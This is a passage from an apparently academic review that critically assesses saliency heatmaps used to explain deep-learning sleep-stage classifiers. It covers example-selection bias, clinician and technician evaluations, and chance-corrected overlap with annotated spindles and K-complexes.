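In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Interpretable Analysis of EEG Sleep Stage Scoring*, Vilamala, Madsen and Hansen (2017) used spectrograms, which are images with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Each image covered 150 seconds, made up of the epoch being scored, the two before it and the two after. They took a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs and trained it further on recordings from 20 sleepers. Their maps are similar to plain gradient maps, but they use the derivative of the training penalty rather than of the class score, and they average over all of one sleeper's epochs in a given stage.

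The N2 map showed higher sensitivity near the top of the 12–15 Hz band in the current epoch, and below 1.5 Hz across the whole image. Vilamala and colleagues wrote that this "might correspond" to spindles and K-complexes. They averaged over epochs, so the map doesn't depend on a single favorable one, but they chose the sleeper on whom the network performed best. Averaging also removes the timing, so the map can't show whether the sensitivity at 13 Hz coincided with spindles. The hypothetical network described earlier, which responds to steady 12–15 Hz background, could produce a similar band.

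Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Micro SleepNet*, drew heatmaps over raw EEG. Their network is small enough to run on a phone, classifies one epoch at a time and has the final layers that CAM requires. One figure shows examples from all five stages, all of them correctly classified. K-complexes and spindles are both highlighted in N2, and the authors conclude that the network has learned the AASM criteria. They mention no independent annotation of the waveforms.

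That conclusion is too strong even if the map is accurate, because this network, like Sleep-CAM, can't apply the rules that depend on earlier epochs. The map is also coarse. It has 37 positions, and the layer sizes in the paper imply that each can depend on about 15 seconds of signal, so a bright spot over a K-complex could reflect something several seconds away.

The N1 example is as convincing as the others, with theta waves (4–7 Hz) and vertex sharp waves highlighted. But the network's F1 score for N1 was only 0.27 to 0.35 across three datasets, far below its score for any other stage. The figure includes only correct classifications, so readers can't see this poor performance from it.

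### Two papers from 2026

*MFSleepNet* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines EEG with eye channels and shows 15 epochs, one per stage from each of three datasets. Red shading on the signals marks spindles in N2, slow waves in N3 and bursts of eye movement in REM. The shading is an improvement because it lets readers see what the authors count as a match. But Gui and colleagues don't say who did the shading, or whether that person had already seen the heatmap. They write that bright regions in N2 "often" coincide with spindle-like activity, though the figures include only three N2 epochs.

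They also observe that the bright regions generally follow large changes in amplitude, which suggests a simpler explanation. Spindles and K-complexes are among the larger events in N2, so a map that follows amplitude will tend to highlight them even if the network treats them like any other large deflection. Gui and colleagues left body movements in their data, so they could have checked whether the maps highlight those too.

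On one of the datasets, the Sleep Heart Health Study, the network was 88% accurate when the training and test data included epochs from the same sleepers. On five new sleepers, its accuracy fell to between 52% and 58%. Gui and colleagues then retrained only the final classification layers on a tenth of each new sleeper's epochs, and accuracy rose to between 82% and 87%. Retraining left each epoch's feature maps unchanged, so only the weights that Grad-CAM gives them could change. A spindle could therefore be bright in the heatmaps from both versions, although the version before retraining misclassified nearly half the epochs. Printing both heatmaps side by side would have shown whether a plausible heatmap indicates how well the network works on a new person.

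Alhazmi (2026) interprets the heatmaps in *SleepStageNet* more cautiously. The network stages the sleep of stroke patients from two EEG channels, two eye channels and a chin channel. Its encoder has a slow branch with long filters and a fast branch with short ones. The figure shows Grad-CAM maps for each branch over the signal from C3, one of the EEG electrodes, with a row for each sleep stage. The epochs come from the validation data of one of ten trained models, and Alhazmi calls them "representative" without explaining how they were chosen. Several slow-branch maps are broad, and some fast-branch maps are narrower. Alhazmi states that the displayed epochs have no independent annotation of spindles or K-complexes, calls the maps qualitative, and treats their physiological interpretation as a hypothesis to test.

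Based on the layer sizes, each position in the slow branch's map covers about 3.3 seconds of signal, compared with 0.3 seconds in the fast branch. The difference between broad and narrow highlights therefore comes largely from the architecture, and would probably appear even if neither branch had learned anything about slow waves or spindles. An encoder with only one branch agreed with the scorers equally well (a kappa of 0.635, against 0.634 for two), so the apparent specialisation of the branches brought no measurable benefit.

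The first layer of each branch also mixes all five channels, so the map can't show which channel a highlight came from. A highlight drawn over C3 may come from an eye movement at the same moment. Blanking C4, the other EEG channel, reduced agreement almost three times as much as blanking C3.

### A study of 1,637 children's recordings

In *An explainable deep-learning model to stage sleep states in children* (2023), Vaquerizo-Villar, Gutiérrez-Tobal and colleagues make the most ambitious use of example heatmaps. They used 1,637 recordings of children aged five to ten with suspected sleep apnoea. They trained on half the recordings, tuned on a quarter and tested on the remaining 410, which contained 488,439 epochs. The best of their three networks has 12 convolutional blocks and receives 120 seconds from one EEG channel, covering the epoch to classify, the two before it and the one after.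 It agreed with the scorers on 86.9% of test epochs, with a kappa of 0.827.

Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM map at every layer, rescaled the maps, stretched them to the same length and averaged them. While designing the study, they had noticed that early layers highlighted short patterns and later layers longer ones, and they believed that averaging would make the patterns of each sleep stage easier to identify. Averaging is reasonable for display, but they chose it partly for how well it brings out recognisable waveforms, which is a test of plausibility. The average doesn't correspond to any single step in the network's computation, and it gives early layers the same weight as those nearest the decision.

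Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues show heatmaps for 22 epochs from the test set: ten correct classifications, four "interesting" patterns and eight errors. They chose the epochs and also, for each one, a region they considered relevant to enlarge beside the map. Two of the correct examples are N2 epochs, and the paper describes K-complexes and spindles as the features highlighted in that stage. The recordings came with annotations of sleep stages and breathing events, but the paper mentions no separate annotation of spindles or K-complexes, so the researchers apparently identified the waveforms themselves. They report the same highlighted features in recordings from a second hospital, although those recordings had no stage labels to check the network's classifications against.

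#### Finding likely errors

According to the abstract, the heatmaps helped to identify epochs that the network was likely to misclassify, but the evidence in the paper comes from two simpler measures. The first is how close an epoch is to a change in the network's predicted stage; 55.1% of the errors were within one epoch of such a change. The second is the probability that the network gave its chosen stage, which was above 80% for three-quarters of all epochs but below 80% for nearly three-quarters of the errors. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that about 39% of the epochs below 80% were wrong, compared with about 4% of the rest. A technician could use this probability to decide which epochs to review, without a heatmap.

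Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues used the maps afterwards to explain the network's errors. In the eight examples, they found features of both the predicted stage and the scorer's stage, such as slow waves that resemble K-complexes. This mixture may well be why the network went wrong. However, the test set contained about 64,000 errors, and correctly classified epochs near a change of stage may contain just as much of a mixture. In a fair comparison, a reviewer would examine maps of correct and incorrect epochs, matched for closeness to a transition, without knowing which were which.

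#### The proposed stage markers

Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues also propose four patterns that the AASM rules do not use to identify these stages, and suggest that such findings could improve the rules:

| Pattern | Stage | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Beta waves (13–30 Hz) | Wake | The child has open eyes and is thinking or looking around |
| Beta waves, then low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity | N1 | The child is falling asleep, or has had an arousal linked to a breathing event |
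| A sharp deflection, then a spindle | N2 | N1 has sharp vertex waves and N3 has spindles, so the combination points to N2 |
| A short high-frequency burst | REM | Scalp muscles are briefly active, which helps when there is no chin channel |

A spindle can already start N2 under the existing rules, so the N2 marker adds little to them. It could still help separate N2 from N3, but only if the combination is rarer in N3. Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues note that spindles often accompany slow oscillations, which also occur in deep sleep.

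To confirm any of these markers, researchers would first need to define it precisely enough that someone could find it without seeing the heatmap or the stage label. They could then count how often it occurs in each stage. Suppose the high-frequency burst appeared in 20% of REM epochs and 5% of others. The test set has 68,785 REM epochs and 419,654 others, so the burst would appear in about 13,800 REM epochs and about 21,000 others. Most epochs with the burst would then come from other stages, even though it would be four times as common in REM. The paper calls the burst a strong indicator but gives neither percentage.

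Such a count would test a claim about sleep, but not whether the network uses the burst. To test a new scoring rule in practice, researchers would separately check whether scorers who use it agree more often on recordings that were not used to discover it.

### How the choice of examples limits the evidence

An example heatmap can expose a gross fault. If it highlights the edge of the epoch or a spike from a loose electrode, that alone justifies a closer look. But this mainly helps researchers who look through many maps, because readers see only the published ones. An example can also suggest a hypothesis, which is how Alhazmi treats the SleepStageNet maps.

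An example heatmap can't show how often the highlight covers a spindle, because the papers don't report how many maps were examined or how many missed. Even a method that placed the peak at random would produce good examples. If a typical 30-second N2 epoch contains three one-second spindles, a random peak would fall on a spindle in 10% of epochs, or within a second of one in about 30%. Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues had 158,005 N2 epochs in their test set, so even the 10% rate would give them nearly 16,000 convincing pictures to choose from.

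Example heatmaps can mislead without any dishonesty, because someone who wants to illustrate N2 will naturally pick an epoch with a clear spindle. Alhazmi and Vaquerizo-Villar and colleagues both call their examples "representative", as does *Neural network architectures and normalization techniques for automated sleep stage classification*, which shows similar maps for rodents, but none describes a sampling procedure. Many N2 epochs have no clear spindle or K-complex. A map would be most informative for those epochs, because it is much less obvious what the network could be responding to.

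Choosing epochs at random would fix the bias, but a few examples would still not be enough to estimate the match rate. If the three N2 epochs in *MFSleepNet* were a random sample and the map matched a spindle in all of them, the true match rate could still be as low as 37% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). For two epochs, the limit is 22%. Sixty random epochs without a miss would raise the limit to 95%, and sixty small heatmaps would fit in a supplement.

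A larger sample wouldn't help if the authors could count any result as a success. The study of children's sleep treated highlights on waveforms from the AASM rules as evidence that the network had found the right features, and highlights elsewhere as possible new markers. *Anti-correlation time-frequency synergy and dual-granularity fusion for sleep stage classification* interprets its maps even more freely. Its authors chose "typical samples" of each stage. The Wake map highlighted one fluctuating region and three stable ones, which they took as signs of changing alertness and of quiet rest. The REM map covered both peaks and flat stretches, which they thought might reflect vivid dreaming. They concluded that the maps "confirm" that part of their network picks out useful regions of the signal. It is hard to think of a heatmap that they could not have explained this way. Authors could avoid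 this problem by stating, before they compute any maps, which highlights would count against their interpretation.

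## What clinicians find when they check the heatmaps

A sleep specialist can tell a K-complex from a similar-looking deflection and can recognise when a highlight falls on a loose electrode. Having a specialist check the heatmaps therefore addresses a weakness of the published examples, in which researchers often decide for themselves what counts as a spindle. But the specialist sees only the signal and the map, not the network's computation, and so can judge only whether the highlights are plausible, although this sometimes reveals a fault that others would miss.

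### How a review works

The organiser of a review first decides which signals to show the clinician. A clinician who sees all the EEG, eye and chin channels can confirm, for instance, that a slow deflection came from an eye movement. Showing only the channel that the network received gives the clinician the same evidence as the network, but makes REM and N1 harder to score.

The clinician then marks the waveforms, ideally before seeing the heatmap. Many bursts of 12 Hz activity are borderline, and a clinician may call a doubtful one a spindle because the heatmap is bright there. Hiding the predicted stage helps too, because a person who expects N2 will look for spindles. Clinicians usually draw a box from the start of a waveform to its end. If two clinicians draw boxes separately, the organiser can see how well they agree before comparing either with the heatmap.

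Finally, someone lays the heatmap over the specialist's boxes and judges how well they match. This judgement is most open to interpretation when it is given in words. Suppose the specialist boxes two K-complexes and a spindle, and the map has three bright patches, one on each K-complex and one on ordinary background. One reader could call this close agreement because the map marks two of the three waveforms, while another could call it poor because the map misses the spindle and highlights background.

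Ratings make such judgements easier to compare. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, 21 eye specialists scored heatmaps of retinal scans on a Likert scale, a fixed set of graded answers. With that many raters, we can tell whether a high average reflects general approval or a few generous scores, but the ratings still measure how sensible the maps look. Horie and colleagues calculated an overlap score for Sleep-CAM instead of relying on such judgements, but that score depends on the same boxes.

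### Two specialists and one epoch per stage

Sharma and colleagues followed much of this procedure for their nine-epoch sleep-staging network. The reviewers were two sleep specialists from the neurology department of the National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences in Bangalore, both co-authors. They received the same single-channel EEG as the network, with no eye or chin signals, and used the waveforms in green boxes to decide on a stage.

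Sharma and colleagues call the evaluation single-blind but don't say what they hid from the specialists. The boxes are independent of the heatmap if it was hidden, but if only the stage label was hidden, the specialists could have seen the highlights while searching for waveforms.

The results consist of one displayed epoch per stage and a description of each:

| Stage | Boxed waveforms | Sharma and colleagues' description |
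|---|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha waves | The model recognises alpha waves |
| N1 | Vertex sharp waves, alpha and delta waves | It partially identifies vertex and delta waves |
| N2 | Spindle and K-complexes | It prioritises K-complexes |
| N3 | Delta waves | It detects delta waves |
| REM | Low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity | It classifies REM well |

They conclude from these examples that the network's focus closely matches that of sleep experts. The N2 row supports this for K-complexes, but its description doesn't mention the spindle that the specialists had boxed. The N1 row is even weaker support, because delta waves aren't a marker of N1 under the AASM rules, so highlighting them hardly shows that the network scores N1 as an expert would. In REM, low-amplitude activity can fill most of an epoch, so a highlight almost anywhere would land on it. The REM description also concerns the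 network's accuracy rather than the position of the highlight.

Having specialists mark the waveforms is better than printing figures with no independent annotation, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many epochs the specialists reviewed, how often the two agreed, or what share of the highlights fell inside a box. If the specialists were blinded to the heatmap, it couldn't bias their boxes, but the choice of which epochs to print could still be biased.

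An expert's marks are perhaps most useful when the network is wrong. *NeuroSleepNet* (2025) presents maps of attention weights, which set how much each part of the signal contributes to the network's later calculations. In one N2 epoch, the weights were high on a spindle that an expert had labelled. In another epoch, which the network misclassified, they were high on a deflection that resembled a K-complex but wasn't one. A reader without training could easily have counted this as another success. The paper's explanation is that the network mistook the deflection for a K-complex. This is reasonable, but the map alone can't confirm it, because the network might have labelled the epoch the same way without the deflection.

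### Stroke patients and a network trained on healthy sleepers

*AI Generalisation Gap In Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging*, a later paper by Bose, Maiti and colleagues, gave clinicians a harder case. The team included several of the same researchers and both NIMHANS specialists. The paper introduced iSLEEPS, a set of overnight recordings from 100 people who had had an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked blood vessel). Their mean age was about 50, and 61% had moderate or severe sleep apnoea. The network had the same design as before, with one EEG channel as its input.

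| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 329 typical sleepers from the Sleep Heart Health Study | Sleepers from the same study | 87.8% |
| The same typical sleepers | Stroke patients | 55.1% |
| Stroke patients | Other stroke patients | 74.7% |

Accuracy fell by 32.7 points when the network trained on typical sleepers was tested on stroke patients. Training on patients recovered 19.6 of those points. The other 13.1 are probably due at least partly to the difficulty of scoring the patients' recordings and to the smaller training set.

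Bose and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for every epoch from a few randomly chosen patients to find out why the first network did so badly. They give the number of patients as five in their description of the experiments and four in the results. An eight-hour night has 960 epochs, so either number means several thousand maps. Choosing the patients at random avoids the bias of hand-picking them.

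Medical experts reported that the maps often highlighted irrelevant signal, such as widespread slowing of the EEG, intermittent bursts of delta waves, or artefacts from movement and electrodes, instead of spindles, K-complexes or changes in alpha. The mismatch was greatest around transitions between N1 and N2, and in REM. Bose and colleagues also mention highlights on asymmetries between the two halves of the brain. The network couldn't have detected an asymmetry from one channel, so the experts must have relied on what they knew about the patients or saw in other channels.

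The finding about slowing suggests that the network may be labelling slow activity caused by a stroke as deep sleep (N3). Large slow waves are good evidence for N3 in a healthy sleeper, but after a stroke they can come from the injury, and a network trained without stroke patients may well not distinguish the two. A clinician can recognise this possibility from a heatmap, and an engineer could then check whether the network labels too many of these epochs N3.

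#### One correct epoch and one incorrect epoch

Bose and colleagues show two epochs to illustrate the review. The network correctly classified one, which contains alpha waves that the experts marked with a green box, but the heatmap is concentrated on signal they considered irrelevant. The network misclassified the other epoch, which contains K-complexes and spindles, and the heatmap there lies closer to the marked waveforms.

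If attention to irrelevant signal caused the errors, one would expect the opposite. Bose and colleagues interpret this as a disconnect between clinical reasoning and the model's behaviour, but each epoch has several possible explanations. If the map for the correctly classified epoch is accurate, the network may have reached the right stage from the background or from the eight neighbouring epochs in its input. The map may also be wrong, and the network may have used the alpha waves.

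The misclassified epoch is more instructive because a reviewer would tend to approve its map. Grad-CAM shows evidence for one chosen stage, normally the one the network predicted. If the network labelled this epoch N3, a highlight near a K-complex could mark the cause of the mistake, since K-complexes and delta waves have much the same frequencies. The map would then correctly show what led to the error, but an expert who saw only that the highlight was near the right waveforms would be reassured.

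Two epochs can't show which pattern is typical, but the team had enough maps to count how often each one occurred. Suppose the network classified 110 of 200 epochs correctly, and experts who didn't know its predictions judged the map irrelevant for 66 of those and for 54 of the 90 it got wrong. The rate would be 60% in both groups, so irrelevant highlights would not help to explain the errors. Bose and colleagues don't report the rate for either group. They also don't mention hiding the predictions from the experts, who may have looked harder for faults if they knew how badly the network had done.

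The team's own analysis of sleep patterns suggests another explanation for the poor transfer. The probability of moving from N2 to Wake was 0.354 in the stroke patients and 0.164 in a group of healthy sleepers. The average length of an unbroken run of one stage alone separated the two groups perfectly. The network's recurrent layers learn how stages follow one another, so layers trained on long, stable runs could make mistakes on fragmented nights even if the encoder detected every spindle. A Grad-CAM map from the encoder would not reveal this problem. On the project page for *AI Generalisation Gap In Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging*, the researchers write more cautiously that the poor transfer "might be due to" attention to uninformative signal.

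The paper also includes a map from the network trained on patients, for an N2 epoch that it classified correctly, with boxes around the K-complexes and spindles. The paper describes this map as better focused and suggests that this network has captured the patients' sleep more fully. A fairer comparison would show experts both networks' maps for the same epochs, in random order, without telling them which network produced each map.

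### Looking for artefacts in intensive care

Neurologists have also used heatmaps to check whether a network that predicts recovery relies on artefacts. Jonas, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic and prognostic EEG analysis of critically ill patients*, trained a network on recordings from 358 patients with impaired consciousness in four Swiss hospitals. The network received ten-second segments from nine EEG channels. The researchers deliberately left in blinks, muscle activity and movement, so the network could have learned from them.

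Their maps avoid two of the problems with Grad-CAM. The network ends in the averaging step and single output layer that CAM requires, so averaging the gradient loses no information. They also drew separate maps for favourable and unfavourable outcomes, so the evidence for each stays visible. In one patient who recovered well, sleep spindles counted towards a favourable outcome, while a K-complex in the same ten seconds counted slightly against it.

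Many highlights made medical sense. A regular alpha rhythm at the back of the head counted towards recovery, and stretches of almost flat EEG counted against it. Blinks also counted towards recovery, which Jonas and colleagues find reasonable because a patient who moves is usually in a lighter coma. By the same reasoning, muscle activity should be a good sign, but the maps usually showed it counting against recovery. There may be a medical explanation, but they don't offer one. Among the 34 recordings in which the network confidently predicted a poor outcome for a patient who recovered, four contained large movement artefacts and three contained strong muscle artefacts. Such an error could contribute to a decision to withdraw treatment, so even a suspicion that muscle activity causes it is worth testing.

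Jonas and colleagues also report that in many segments they could not explain the highlighting from the EEG, but they don't give a count. Papers with a few example heatmaps rarely mention such cases. An unexplained highlight could mean a poor map, a pattern that neurologists don't know, or a feature that is hard to see. One colour bar also covers all nine channels, so a reviewer has to guess which of them mattered.

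Their review of confident predictions shows that finding a familiar pattern is little help in judging whether the network is right. They examined every recording that contained a ten-second segment classified with at least 90% certainty. A continuous background with one dominant frequency, which an expert would expect with a favourable outcome, appeared in 40 of the 68 recordings (59%) where the network correctly predicted that outcome and in 10 of the 19 (53%) where it wrongly predicted it.

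The network was not as good as the experts, even though it resembled their judgement. Given one patient who recovered well and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly about 70% of the time. An earlier classifier based on features that neurologists had scored by eye was correct 79% of the time, although it also had information about how the EEG reacted to stimulation, which the network lacked.

### What sleep technicians asked for

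Reviewers in these studies judged whether a map was reasonable, but a technician has the more practical task of deciding whether to accept the network's label. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, interviewed ten sleep technicians from three hospitals about automatic scoring. Two had never used it, and the other eight preferred to ignore it, deleting the software's labels and scoring the night themselves.

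Half of the technicians named the lack of explanation as a main barrier, and eight wanted explanations based on the patterns they had trained with. One said that technicians need to check whether the algorithm uses appropriate features, such as spindles. That check requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what the model used. A box around a spindle doesn't establish that the label depended on it. It shows only that the epoch contains a spindle, which the technician could have seen without the box.

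Hwang and colleagues then built a system around a convolutional network, with weekly advice from one of the technicians. It displayed four kinds of information:

- Boxes around spindles, K-complexes and similar patterns
- Blocks that mark delta waves, so that a technician can count them
- A shaded surface that shows changes in alpha activity
- Pink highlights where the gradient of the network's output was large

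The first three came from the network's convolutional filters, which the team had edited. At the technician's request, they removed fast activity from the delta filters and set the spindle filter to zero outside the spindle. This made the display cleaner. But if the network still used the original filters to compute its labels, the boxes showed what an improved spindle detector had found rather than what the network had responded to.

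The system also showed only the information relevant to the predicted stage. For an epoch that the network labelled N2, technicians saw boxes around spindles and K-complexes but no delta blocks. The technician who advised on the design had found several sets of information on one screen hard to read, and had warned that choosing among them would slow down scorers, who typically spend five to ten seconds on an epoch. But when the network labelled an N3 epoch as N2, the display left out the delta blocks that would have helped technicians notice the error.

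#### Effects on scoring

Nine technicians tested the system on recordings from people with sleep disorders. They scored some epochs with the full system and again with the network's label alone. They scored others with the full system and again with no computer help. Hwang and colleagues compared their answers with the dataset's labels, using the average F1 score over the five stages, on a scale of 0 to 100:

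| Comparison | Score without explanations | Score with explanations | Reported P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label alone, all technicians | 60.2 | 61.3 | 0.09 |
| Network's label alone, under five years' experience | 56.8 | 60.6 | 0.05 |
| Network's label alone, isolated epochs | 46.6 | 50.3 | 0.03 |
| No computer help, all technicians | 43.2 | 68.0 | 0.004 |

The last row shows by far the largest difference, but it combines the effect of the explanations with that of the labels. Explanations alone added about one point overall and nearly four points for the less experienced technicians, but there were only four people in that group. Even these results are fragile. The test statistics for the second and third rows match the reported P values only if the tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for improvement. Two-sided tests would give about 0.10 and 0.05. Hwang and colleagues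 also give different P values in their discussion, 0.17 for all technicians and 0.02 for the less experienced ones.

More importantly, the explanations didn't help technicians catch more of the network's mistakes. The network mislabelled 121 of the 392 test epochs. Hwang and colleagues had expected wrong labels to come with strange explanations, which would make the errors easier to notice. Technicians changed 28.5% of the wrong labels whether or not they had explanations. The share they changed to the correct stage rose only slightly, from 15.7% to 16.4%.

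The technicians' trust in the network did increase, and seven of the nine said the system helped them review predictions. When they disagreed with the network, they often accepted after seeing the explanations that its label had some basis. Even one who disliked the system came to find the network reasonable "on some level". It is a poor combination for technicians to trust the network more without getting better at catching errors, although nine technicians are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

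One technician noticed from the heatmaps that the network tended to mistake sweat artefacts, which are slow drifts in the signal, for delta waves. The technician then checked the marked waves more carefully whenever the network predicted N3. Finding this fault didn't require proof that the map was faithful, because the technician could see that the marked waves weren't delta waves and look again at the label.

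Newer systems come closer to the explanations that the technicians described. *SleepVLM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that processes both images and text to give a written reason for each stage, tied to the AASM rules. A technician can compare that reason directly with the manual. But a model can mention a spindle in its explanation without having used it to choose the stage, and the same is true of highlighting one.

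### More accurate or only more confident?

Hwang and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation together, so they couldn't measure the effect of saliency highlights alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts had better results for both opinions and decisions.

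In one experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. Thirty-one percent of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong.

Small samples weaken much of this literature. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well designed it is. Sharma and colleagues had two specialists and Hwang and colleagues had nine technicians, so both studies would fall below that threshold.

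Heatmaps can help when they draw attention to a genuine sign. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared clinicians who saw only a model's prediction of a genetic syndrome with others who also saw explanations. On one photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, which the model identified correctly, the group with explanations improved more and was more confident. An expert suggested that the map had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers chose this photograph because the two groups differed so much on it, so it doesn't show how often maps help. Even an unfaithful map could have helped here, because the slant of the eyes is useful evidence for a clinician whether or not the model used it.

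*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a study design that would suit sleep staging. Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors, looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They worked first without AI, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and finally with up to 12 boxes around the regions that contributed most to the prediction. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the boxes from that of the prediction, though the ophthalmologists may also improve with practice if the order never changes. Each box was as large as the area the model used to compute that piece of evidence. The equivalent for SleepXAI would be a box 1.3 seconds wide, so technicians would see how imprecise each highlight is.

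A sleep study could add a fourth condition, in which technicians see a plausible but false map, such as boxes that a separate detector draws around spindles. If these boxes raised accuracy and confidence as much as the real map did, the benefit would come from pointing out spindles, and the technicians would have learned nothing about how the network reached its label.

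## Measured overlap between heatmaps and annotated waveforms

A specialist inspecting heatmaps judges one epoch at a time. If an expert first marks every spindle and K-complex in a recording, a computer can compare the marks with the heatmaps for all the epochs, so nobody has to pick examples. The overlap still measures plausibility, not faithfulness. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap would occur by chance and whether another expert would have marked the same waveforms.

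### Overlap and chance

Suppose spindles fill 3 of the 30 seconds in an epoch, and an analyst compares them with the top tenth of the map, which is also 3 seconds. If the map is unrelated to spindles, on average a tenth of the highlighted time, or 0.3 seconds, will fall on them. An overlap of 1.5 seconds is therefore five times chance. The analyst could also rescale the overlap as in kappa, so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match: (1.5 − 0.3) / (3 − 0.3) = 0.44.

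The chance level depends on how much of the epoch the waveform fills. Tapia-Rivas, Estévez and Cortes-Briones (2024), in *A robust deep learning detector for sleep spindles and K-complexes*, list the frequency and average length of the waveforms in several sets of expert marks. Three of the sets come from the Montreal Archive of Sleep Studies (MASS), and the fourth is MODA, in which dozens of experts reached a consensus on each spindle. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

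| Marks | Events per minute | Average length (s) | Seconds per epoch | Chance overlap with the top tenth (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS spindles, first expert | 2.72 | 0.83 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| MASS spindles, second expert | 6.02 | 1.20 | 3.61 | 0.36 |
| MODA spindles, consensus | 3.52 | 0.84 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| MASS K-complexes, one expert | 2.49 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The two MASS experts marked spindles in recordings from the same 15 people, but the second marked three times as much spindle time. If half a second of a map's top tenth falls on marked spindles, the overlap is 4.4 times chance using the first expert's marks but only 1.4 times using the second's. Readers therefore can't tell from the raw overlap alone whether a result is good.

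Chance overlap also varies from epoch to epoch. Most maps are smooth, so the top tenth usually consists of a few long patches, and one of these can easily land on a spindle by luck. To measure this, an analyst can shift the map along the epoch by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the start, and recompute the overlap. Repeating this many times shows how much overlap to expect by chance from patches of that length. Comparing each map with the marks from a different epoch also helps, since some maps may peak in the same part of every epoch.

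### Spindles and K-complexes in Sleep-CAM

Horie and colleagues compared Sleep-CAM's heatmaps with annotated waveforms. They divided their 109 nights into seven parts and trained seven versions of the network, testing each on the part left out of its training. For the comparison, they used separate recordings from three healthy people in their twenties, each covering one sleep cycle (typically about 90 minutes). An expert marked alpha and delta waves, spindles, K-complexes, arousals, and rapid and slow eye movements. The marks have half-second resolution, or 60 intervals per epoch, and run slightly longer than the waveforms.

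Horie and colleagues applied all seven versions to these recordings and kept the correctly classified epochs. Within each epoch, they ranked the intervals by their value on the map for the correct stage, then calculated how often each waveform occurred at each rank. This accounts for chance because a waveform unrelated to the map would be equally common at every rank, however much of the epoch it filled.

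Spindles in N2, alpha in Wake, delta waves in N3, rapid eye movements in REM and slow eye movements in N1 all clustered at high heatmap values. K-complexes in N2 did not, although scorers treat them as equally strong evidence for that stage as spindles. Arousals also rarely had high values. The heatmap was sometimes high where the expert had marked nothing.

The sample is only three people, and the seven versions of the network produce similar maps for them, so one unusual sleeper could influence the results a good deal. Horie and colleagues present the results as graphs, without a summary score or a measure of uncertainty. Sleep-CAM receives six EEG channels, two eye channels and a chin channel but produces only one map for each stage. A high value during a slow eye movement could therefore come partly from a change in the EEG at the same moment. This matters less for spindles, which have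 no obvious counterpart in the eye and chin channels.

Horie and colleagues attribute the K-complex result to Sleep-CAM's structure, which makes it hard for the network to judge how long a wave lasts and so to tell K-complexes from delta waves of the same frequency. They explain the arousal result similarly, saying that the network can't easily detect a change in the EEG's main frequency unless a body movement accompanies it.

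This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by giving the network longer filters. Neural networks can learn to recognise K-complexes. Tapia-Rivas and colleagues' detector, SEED, achieved an F1 score of 83.7% for K-complexes and 80.8% for spindles marked by the same expert. But SEED had the advantage of training on marked K-complexes and using 20 seconds of context. Sleep-CAM had only stage labels to learn from, and perhaps spindles and other features predicted those labels well enough. The pattern may not hold for other networks, since Sharma and colleagues' example N2 map favoured K-complexes over a spindle.

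### What a low value on the map rules out

Sleep-CAM's map averages exactly to the class score, so low values at the K-complexes mean that those intervals contribute little to the N2 score. With a method like Grad-CAM, a low value might instead be an error in the explanation. Horie and colleagues' result therefore makes it unlikely that K-complexes were the main support for N2 in the epochs they examined.

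It does not follow that the network ignores K-complexes. In this invented epoch, a spindle fills four of the 60 intervals and a K-complex fills two:

| | Background (54 intervals) | Spindle (4) | K-complex (2) | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 map | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.17 |
| N3 map | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.58 |

The N2 score is 0.59 higher than the N3 score. If ordinary background replaced the K-complex and the other intervals kept their values, the N2 score would rise to 1.20 and the N3 score would fall to 0.50, widening the gap to 0.70. The network therefore uses this K-complex as evidence against N2.

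We would expect this if Horie and colleagues' explanation is right, because a network that confuses K-complexes with delta waves should treat them as evidence for N3. High values at the K-complexes in the N3 map for the same N2 epochs would suggest this confusion, while unremarkable values in the maps for all five stages would suggest that the network largely ignores K-complexes.

Ranking also hides the size of the values. If a K-complex has a value of 1.9 and everything else in the epoch is close to 2.0, the K-complex ranks at the bottom but supports N2 almost as much as the rest of the signal does.

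Leaving out misclassified epochs could also affect the measured overlap. If a K-complex is the only clear sign of N2 in an epoch and the network doesn't recognise it, the network will probably choose the wrong stage, and the epoch will drop out of the analysis. In the N2 epochs that remain, the network found enough evidence for N2, often from something other than a K-complex. We can therefore learn little from them about how the network handles epochs whose label depends on a K-complex.

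### An automatic detector as the reference

Marking waveforms by hand is slow, so some researchers use software instead. In *TRIER*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2020) wanted sleep-staging networks to begin with filters that resemble recognisable waveforms. They first trained a simple network that compares the shape of each filter with the signal, ignoring amplitude. Each filter learns only from the stretch of signal it matches best. They then copied these filters into the first layer of several existing networks and trained them as usual.

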